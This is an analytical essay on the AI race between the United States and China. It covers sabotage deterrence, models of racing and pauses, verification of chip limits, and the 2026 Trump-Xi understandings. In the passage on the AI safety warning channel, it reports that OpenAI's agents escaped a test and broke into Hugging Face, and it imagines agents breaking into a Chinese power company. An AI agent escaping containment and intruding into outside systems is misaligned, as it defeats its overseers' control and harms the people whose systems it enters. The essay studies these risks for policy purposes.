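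Holding back is worth 0 only if the rival holds back too. If a state expects its rival to win, holding back means a loss, L, and the chance of sabotage needed to deter the state from racing rises to (V + L)/(V + C). With V and C at 100 and L at 60, sabotage has to succeed more than 80% of the time. If L is as large as C, no chance of sabotage is high enough, because racing can't leave the state worse off than holding back. Hendrycks and colleagues see this attitude in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials who share it might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

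### What the rivals would have to see and agree on

Critics, including Wildeford and Delaney in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), doubt that the real threat could be strong or clear enough. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says a central assumption of the plan is that rivals can watch for some stage of AI progress and interrupt it in time to prevent superintelligence. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made a different proposal in 2023, that countries agree on a moratorium and be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. That threat would enforce a written agreement between governments, whereas MAIM leaves each government to judge for itself.

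Satellite images can show data centres and their power lines, but not whether the chips inside are running existing models for customers or training a new one. A better training method may be invisible from outside. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that even people with full access to a model often misjudge what it can do. A government would need spies inside its rival's laboratory, and would have to trust their reports enough to start a confrontation.

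The threat of sabotage works only if a rival can stop the project as well as see it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, ask how vulnerable a well-funded, state-backed project would be to cyberattack. If such projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable. In the calculation above, with V and C equal, deterrence would fail if better defences cut the saboteurs' chance of success from 70% to 40%.

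This puts MAIM at odds with ordinary security policy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the United States threaten sanctions and diplomatic consequences against states that steal or attack American AI, and calls the lack of a clear posture a significant gap. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also want a more resilient AI industry, though their aim is to avoid disaster whatever the pace of progress. If these policies worked, China would find it harder to sabotage an American project, so the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States less. The defences would also protect models from thieves and terrorists, so a government would be reluctant to give them up for the sake of MAIM.

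It is also hard to say what should trigger sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about a project in which AI does the research on its own successors, but a laboratory would reach that point gradually. If China acts earlier than the Americans expect, they will see it as an unprovoked attack. But waiting for an unmistakable sign would let the Americans keep advancing in steps too small to justify sabotage.

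A rival must also be able to tell restraint from concealment. When a Chinese data centre shuts down, China may have stopped the project or moved it somewhere else. If American officials always assume the project has moved, they give China no reward for stopping. Inspections might show which had happened, if both governments allowed them.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller of RAND considers how states might prevent attacks on their AI projects. He warns that some attacks could stay hidden, which makes them hard to punish. Hidden attacks are also poor deterrents, because engineers whose training run keeps failing may blame their own software, and their government then learns nothing about its rival's resolve. During a crisis, mistaking an accident for sabotage is more dangerous, because a broken cooling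 system could look like the start of an escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that even without MAIM, no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. Because threats of sabotage will come anyway, they argue, governments should try to make them stable. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks states could simply decide not to threaten each other, but it answers the doubts about visibility and triggers less well, because unavoidable threats can still fail. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues for mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war (war to stop a rival from becoming stronger later).

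### Would a nuclear power attack another over AI?

States have gone to war before when they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Citing Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they add that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly.

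Whether a government has reason to sabotage a rival's AI programme depends largely on whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it could not. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its systems off networks, while the attacker cannot rehearse the strike in the real world. A government that accepted this argument would expect to be safe from invasion even if it lost the race, so it would have little reason to bomb a rival's data centres. Mueller replies in effect that what frightened leaders believe about AI matters more than whether it could actually defeat a deterrent.

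Fear both strengthens and weakens deterrence under MAIM. A Chinese threat to attack American superintelligence would be credible only if Chinese leaders were very frightened of it. But if American leaders are equally frightened of Chinese superintelligence, L is large and they are harder to deter. The threat can restrain both sides only if each is confident that the other is holding back.

### The Manhattan Trap

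Katzke and Futerman argue that the likelihood of attack is a reason not to race. They oppose the proposal for an American crash programme, like the Manhattan Project, to build superintelligence. Its advocates assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. The advantage would be decisive only if the new system were so sudden a leap that other states could not keep up, and if it could overcome nuclear retaliation.

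If those assumptions are true, a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, hoping to avoid a wider war. Katzke and Futerman give three reasons the rival might not attack. It may not realise how important superintelligence is, but advocates of racing assume that it does. It may not know about the project, but hiding anything so large is probably impossible. Or it may believe it can still win, in which case the race is close and the United States might lose.

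Winning the race would also be dangerous. Engineers are most likely to lose control of an AI system when its capabilities leap suddenly. If they kept control, whoever ran the system would have extraordinary power at home and abroad, and the project might destroy the democracy it was meant to defend.

This shows that racing is dangerous if the assumptions of those who favour it are correct. To show that racing is irrational, Katzke and Futerman must also show that it is worse than the alternative. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Which dilemma applies depends on how large the dangers of racing are.

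Suppose, using invented numbers, that mutual restraint is worth 0.7 to a state, safe victory 1 and ruin 0. If racing alone carries a 40% chance of ruin, it is worth 0.6 on average, and the state prefers restraint. If the chance of ruin is 20%, racing is worth 0.8, and the state races. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument doesn't establish which case applies. It does make it hard to defend the popular view that superintelligence is powerful enough to overthrow a nuclear state but carries little risk when built in a hurry.

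Racing can also be rational in a trust dilemma if a government is convinced that its rival has already started. The argument applies only to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to build superintelligence from the broader American policy of keeping a technological lead over China, and most of the drones and planning software that armed forces are buying fall under that broader policy.

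### When a pause serves each side

In a trust dilemma, each state would pause if it expected the other to, so both could stop racing without sabotage. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when states would be in this position. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

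In this model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses is slower, but its victory carries no such risk. A safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Here, C is the harm each side suffers from uncontrolled AI in a catastrophe. In the Armstrong model, catastrophe is no worse than defeat when enmity is at its maximum, but in this model it can be much worse.

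Let ℓ be a state's chance of losing when both sides make the same choice, and let σ be the uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. Racing gives a boost of B = 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × ℓ − 1.

If its rival races, it does best to pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × ℓ − 1.

For two evenly matched states, these formulas give the following thresholds:

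| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | A mutual pause can hold if C is at least | Each side pauses whatever the other does if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

A C of 0 would mean that leaders find ruin no worse than defeat. In the top row, they race whenever C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, there are two stable outcomes, one where both sides pause and one where both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. Greater uncertainty makes a pause easier because a sprint is less likely to decide who wins.

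A large lead can make the two sides choose differently. Suppose W is 1, σ is 0.1, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both sides made the same choice. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses but the laggard races, because racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. When C is above about 3.6, both sides pause.

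The model describes a delay better than a ban, because one of the two states still builds superintelligence after both have paused. It also treats each government as a single player and leaves out elections and lobbying.

Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders increasingly fear a catastrophe. They cite an open letter from March 2023 that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, President Biden's executive order on AI safety that October, and the summit at Bletchley Park in Britain the following month. This evidence is dated, since Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and rejected calls for a slowdown in 2026. The opinion polls they cite are also mostly of Americans, but the model holds only if Beijing sees the danger too.

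Rendall and colleagues also think a race would be against both countries' interests, but their argument doesn't depend on a threshold. They name three risks for the United States: losing the race, provoking a war, and losing control of AI. Since nobody can rule out losing control, they think it would be foolish to ignore that risk even if it is improbable.

They also question whether there is a race to superintelligence. China does not appear to be in one, at least publicly, and Washington has loosened its chip controls. The talk of a race comes almost entirely from Americans, and it could push China into starting one. If they are right, the United States would be threatening to sabotage a Chinese project that may not exist, and the threat might persuade Beijing to start one in secret.

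They are less hopeful than Roussel and colleagues about an agreed halt, because better methods may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They would prefer that states research how to control AI and share the results, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. As a precedent, they cite the United States' openness with the Soviet Union about nuclear locks, although it later refused China similar help.

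### The case for going faster

Kreps, a political scientist, argues that slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be a mistake. She defines AGI as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have or intend, and that reaching AGI sooner would shorten this period. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, each deeply uncertain about the other, went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

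AGI might reduce misunderstanding between rivals. Before imposing a blockade, a government could use it to estimate how the other side would interpret the move and where the crisis might lead. Kreps imagines governments and companies running separate simulations with shared methods, so that rivals at least begin from similar forecasts. Such forecasts would be useful in a crisis that neither side wanted, but less so if two governments already understood each other perfectly and both wanted Taiwan.

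Whether speed reduces the total danger also depends on how much it raises the danger in each year. Suppose a slow approach takes ten years with a 1% annual risk of war, or about 9.6% in total. Finishing in three years is safer only if the annual risk stays below about 3.3%. In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners and that the consequences will grow as the technology advances.

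Kreps's history suggests that knowing a rival's capabilities matters more than the speed of development. Both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs by 1955, yet the crisis over Cuba came seven years later. The American fear of a Soviet lead in missiles ended when better intelligence showed how few the Soviet Union had. Her proposal requires governments to observe one another's progress through published tests and measures of computing. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival keeps secrets could put itself at a disadvantage. Governments that managed such openness would be safer at almost any pace. Without it, faster development would leave them less time to correct a bad guess.

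### Slower, hidden or at war

A credible threat of sabotage would probably slow AI a little. Guards, background checks and disconnected networks take up researchers' time, and a government might put off the last and most visible step towards superintelligence. But rivals are unlikely to attack a data centre to stop a better chatbot, so commercial development would continue until it came close to the capabilities they feared. The threat would hardly affect the deployment of drones.

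A state threatened with sabotage is more likely to hide its AI work than to slow it down. If visible progress brings an attack, a state has good reason to spread its work across ordinary-looking sites and publish less about its models. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that nobody could hide a project on today's scale for long, but more efficient methods would make hiding easier. Secrecy would keep outside researchers from examining accidents, so AI could become less safe even if it arrived slightly later.

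War seems the least likely result, because two nuclear powers would have strong reasons to go no further than covert sabotage. The danger would rise sharply if covert methods had failed and one government believed its rival was weeks from a decisive advantage. That government would then have to choose between a physical attack and doing nothing, with no time to check its intelligence.

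## Can adversaries agree on limits while they compete?

A government is less likely to face that choice if it has already agreed on limits with its rival and can check that the rival keeps them. The United States and China made several agreements about AI in 2026 while competing as hard as before. A hotline lowers the risk that one side misreads the other, but leaves both free to build and deploy what they like. A rule on military use of AI restrains deployment. Only a limit on chips, training runs or research slows development, and the two governments have not agreed on one.

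### Promises about use

In February 2023 the US State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which it revised that November. States that endorse it promise to review whether their military AI is lawful, to test it rigorously throughout its life, and to keep the ability to switch off a system that does something unintended. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The February version also called for human control over decisions about nuclear weapons, but the State Department left that provision out of the November version.

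The declaration sets rules for use, so it could restrain deployment, but it isn't legally binding and has no inspections. Despite it, Hegseth listed test and evaluation among his "blockers" in January 2026. The declaration may still help an engineer who wants more time for trials, because he can cite his government's promise.

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their official accounts of the meeting. Agreeing was easy, since neither president wanted to give that decision to a machine. The agreement does little about false alarms like the one Petrov faced, because it covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch because new software had misread a satellite signal would still be keeping the agreement.

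Larger groups of countries have produced even less restraint. A UN group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017. It works by consensus, so a single member can block a text. Its task for 2026 was only to draft elements of a possible agreement, so even if it had succeeded, governments would still have had to negotiate a treaty. In late 2025 a large majority of the UN General Assembly voted for a resolution in favour of moving towards negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

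A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, has lost the support of China and the United States. China signed the call to action at the summit in The Hague in 2023, but did not endorse the document that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in 2024. At A Coruña in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Such documents may help smaller armed forces write their own rules, but they can't restrain a race between two countries that haven't signed.

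### A warning line for AI accidents

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said they would also use their countries' dialogues on AI to prevent its misuse.

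The channel is a confidence-building measure, much like the Cold War hotline. If an American company's agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for the start of an American attack. A prompt warning from Washington, with details of how to block the agents, would give them a reason to wait and a way to limit the damage. But American officials can warn only about an escape that the company has noticed and reported. Chinese officials would also have to believe the warning, and a government that had launched a deliberate attack might call it an accident too.

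Neither side has published the details needed to make the channel work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither has said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The threshold for an alert also matters, because counterparts may stop reading the messages if officials report every minor fault, and a warning may come too late if officials wait until they are certain.

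The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). That could make AI safer and easier to understand, since a Chinese developer might use an American test to find a fault in its own model, but it wouldn't slow development in either country.

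The next round of this dialogue was due by November. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month would advance it, and the presidents did discuss AI there. But as of late November neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials or experts, so it isn't clear that the exchange of testing methods has begun. The United States and China had met earlier to discuss AI risks, in Geneva in May 2024, but they announced no results and held no second round while Biden was president.

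### What did the presidents agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding about military AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he described it in two ways, saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

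These are very different rules. Many warships have defences that can automatically fire at an incoming missile once an officer switches them on. The broad version might forbid this, depending on whether switching the system on counts as human involvement, while the narrow version clearly allows it. Since neither government is known to want a machine that starts an invasion by itself, the narrow version may forbid nothing that either side had planned.

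Neither version specifies what the human has to do. An officer who must approve 200 targets in an hour is involved in every decision but has about 18 seconds for each.

The presidents have not published a text of the understanding. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin released a joint declaration on the same day, but none of its four points concerns AI, as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) shows. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". His remark also covers civilian AI and doesn't mention weapons. Trump said he and Xi agreed that having guardrails was good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

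The two presidents may therefore have meant different things. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. In a dispute over a particular weapon, officials would first have to argue about what the presidents had said. At most, the understanding restrains deployment. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition and American laboratories had to keep their lead.

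### Three companies and one prize

No agreement between the two countries covers the pace of research, so nobody can observe what a limit on it would do. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tried to calculate the effect in two models published in November 2026, one about companies and the other about countries.

In the model of companies, three competitors go through a dangerous period that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to spend on research into stronger models. It spends another 5% on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

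The three companies hurry partly because arriving early improves a company's chance of leading the market. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any one company would ruin all three, but each considers only its own loss, a third of the total, when it decides how fast to go.

Gan adds up the chance of catastrophe month by month and asks how much a month's delay has to take off that total before a company will accept it. The answer is

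N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly cost of waiting, κ is how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. With three companies, a waiting cost of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5, this comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A rule that bound all three companies would leave their relative positions unchanged, and each company's caution would protect the others as well. Together they would accept a month's delay that took only 0.25% off the total.

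| | Computing spent on research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The companies still finish under the common rule because their computing stock doubles every six months. Cutting the share they use for research by a factor of about 800 therefore makes the period less than four times as long.

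The top row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that companies would use half their computing for research. He then set κ so that they would choose to race at that speed. The model can therefore estimate what a common rule would change, but it provides no evidence that companies will race this fast or that the danger is this great. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

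The benefit of delay also depends on what researchers learn in the extra time. Gan assumes that safety research makes every later stage less dangerous. If researchers learned nothing, delay would only mean more months of living with dangerous systems, and with Gan's other numbers unchanged, even a common rule would not slow the companies down. Amodei's hope that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger rests on a similar assumption. Gan's model also leaves out what customers gain from better AI, so the 69 months shouldn't be read as a recommended schedule.

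In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three companies cut its research to 0.06% of its computing, the other two would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. If every company published its findings immediately, that would work as well as a common rule in the model, because no company could get ahead. But foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could read those findings too.

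### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team make sure that its controls work, and bring in an outside auditor. A committee of independent board members is to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. They also don't have to publish what the auditors find.

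Gan uses his model to estimate what such audits might achieve. If they led every company to raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25%, the racing companies would respond by raising the share for research from 50% to 75%, leaving none for customers. This is risk compensation again, but here it would cancel only part of the benefit, and the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. If a common rule also limited research, the same share for safety would reduce the chance to about 4%.

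No real company would stop serving its customers, so the size of this response is unrealistic. Still, the accord is better suited to making AI safer than to delaying it. Its text suggests that turning the four steps into law may make sense, but that alone wouldn't limit how fast AI is developed. Audits could give a future government the information it would need to set such a limit.

A common rule for one country's companies could also let a foreign rival catch up. In Gan's model of countries, a leader whose companies followed the 0.06% rule would lose its lead after about 14 months if the other country kept racing. To slow down for longer without losing its lead, it would need the other country to slow down too.

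### Why a pause becomes harder to keep

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines a leader and a follower six months behind. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because about 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to pick up as the gap closes. A leader can therefore pause for longer than its lead before the follower catches up, if the follower relies on it as heavily as Gan assumes.

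When both countries pause research into stronger models, the gap between them stays the same. Both continue safety research and keep installing chips, and the new chips gradually undermine the agreement. A follower that secretly resumes research a year into the pause is as far behind the leader as it was on the first day, but has four times as much computing power. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power only doubles the speed of research, but that still leaves the leader less time to discover the violation and respond.

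| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up in secret | Monthly rate of discovery needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% |

Inspectors who take ten months to discover a breakout would catch it in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

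Monitoring can deter cheating even if it would miss most attempts. Gan assumes that a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1, and a successful breakout 3.2 to the country that cheats. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own research and both are back in a race. With a chance p of discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so it loses its advantage over keeping the agreement once p reaches about 32%. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, so deterrence doesn't protect against a government that doesn't weigh the expected payoffs.

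Each country gains 1.5 from the pause compared with a race, so monitoring is also worthwhile only if it costs less than that. At the cost Gan assumes, neither country would fund a rate of discovery above 5.6% a month, and deterrence requires a higher rate than that after 18.9 months. From then on, monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would rather race than bear the cost.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would not be worth starting. If restarting research took two months after a breakout was discovered, the agreement would end earlier, at month 10.9. If both countries also agreed to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors confirm it, the pause would become more valuable to both and could last until month 25.5.

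Gan says that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control, and the results change a great deal with them. He also tries the much higher danger from his own scenario, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A country that discovers a breakout would then rather keep waiting than race. The follower knows this, so monitoring can't deter it from breaking out. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat to restart believable, but the pause can then last only until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 28%, the agreement fails almost at once, because a race no longer looks bad enough to make a pause worthwhile.

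We can therefore learn very little from the precise dates. The direction of the effect is more convincing, since a secret programme with more chips should catch up faster whatever the payoffs are. In the model, a pause that also stopped the installation of new chips would remove the cause of the problem. But governments would find that harder to accept, because they want new data centres for hospitals, banks and armed forces as well as for research.

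The window is also shorter when rivals have similar amounts of computing power. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement might therefore be easier to start while one country still has far more chips than the other.

### What inspectors would have to see

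The AI Futures Project has proposed a long pause of this kind, called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and examine data centres, and developers could train models only in centres the inspectors had approved.

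Counting chips would be difficult from the start, because nobody knows how many smuggled chips China has. Suppose a country has a million chips and hides 2% of them. If a large training run takes 100,000 chips 90 days, the hidden 20,000 would need 450 days. Inspectors might accept a 2% error when the countries sign, but a training method that needed half the computing would cut the time to 225 days. The agreement would then need a more accurate count, even if nobody had hidden another chip.

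Inspectors would also have to know what the chips are doing. They may need records of the work, which could reveal a company's methods or a military customer's plans. Gan cites research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model includes the resources spent on monitoring but not this security risk. If monitoring also helped an adversary find targets or steal an AI system, governments might refuse it even where Gan's model predicts they would accept it.

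Rules about human involvement would be even harder to verify. An approval step in a weapon's software may be a few lines of code, which engineers could remove the day after an inspection. An inspector who sees an officer at a console learns little about what would happen in a war, and no armed force would share its combat records with the enemy. The November understanding therefore depends mostly on each side's wish to keep control of its weapons, which may weaken if commanders believe that waiting for human approval will get their ships sunk.

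### Would the other side cheat?

The most common objection to limits is that a rival will sign and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did with germ weapons. A secret AI programme would be at least as tempting, so suspicion of an agreement without inspections would be justified.

Supporters of limits have to show that even a dishonest rival would gain too little by cheating, because the other side would probably notice in time and could resume its own research. An assessment of how to verify the START nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union separated three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready. A country with perfect inspectors can still fail at the third. If its laboratories have dispersed their researchers during a long pause, it may know for months that the rival has broken the limits before it can compete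 again.

Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, so his model leaves out the danger of false alarms. If each country's inspectors wrongly reported a breakout once every 100 months on average, the chance of at least one false report during a three-year pause would be about 51%. The accused country would see its rival restart research for no reason and would probably restart its own. Negotiators would need a procedure for questioning findings, but questioning takes time, and a country that really was cheating would use the procedure to stall.

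Even good terms can't guarantee cooperation. In Gan's model, as in a trust dilemma, a race remains a stable outcome after both countries accept the monitoring.

### Are talks a cover for catching up?

American critics of negotiation also fear that China would use talks to gain time. Gan's results give this some support. A mutual pause keeps the visible gap constant, but the follower keeps installing chips, so it can close the gap faster later. China could comply for two years and then be much better placed to break out than when it signed. But the leader installs more chips too, so it can also move faster if it restarts. Negotiators could reduce the risk by tightening inspections each year or by setting an early date for both sides to resume.

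Talks alone have not yet reduced the US lead much. The Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that the restrictions would stay. A warning channel doesn't improve China's models. Sharing testing methods could help Chinese developers release reliable products sooner, but Americans also benefit if a Chinese model doesn't attack their networks by accident.

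China can make the opposite complaint, that the leader offers limits to keep the follower in second place. It has long refused to join nuclear reduction talks with the United States and Russia, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller, and the declaration from Shenzhen promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date. In Gan's model, if the leader could expect 60% of the control after a race instead of half, the follower would gain less from a pause and be more tempted to break it, and the agreement would last less than three months. Terms that reassure Washington by preserving its lead could therefore weaken Beijing's reason to comply.

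Each side suspects the other of stalling, so both could learn from small commitments that are easy to observe. American officials will soon know whether anyone in Beijing answers the warning channel, and Chinese officials will know whether Washington tells them about the next serious escape. A broken commitment of this kind would harm either side far less than a broken pause. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the November understanding in writing.
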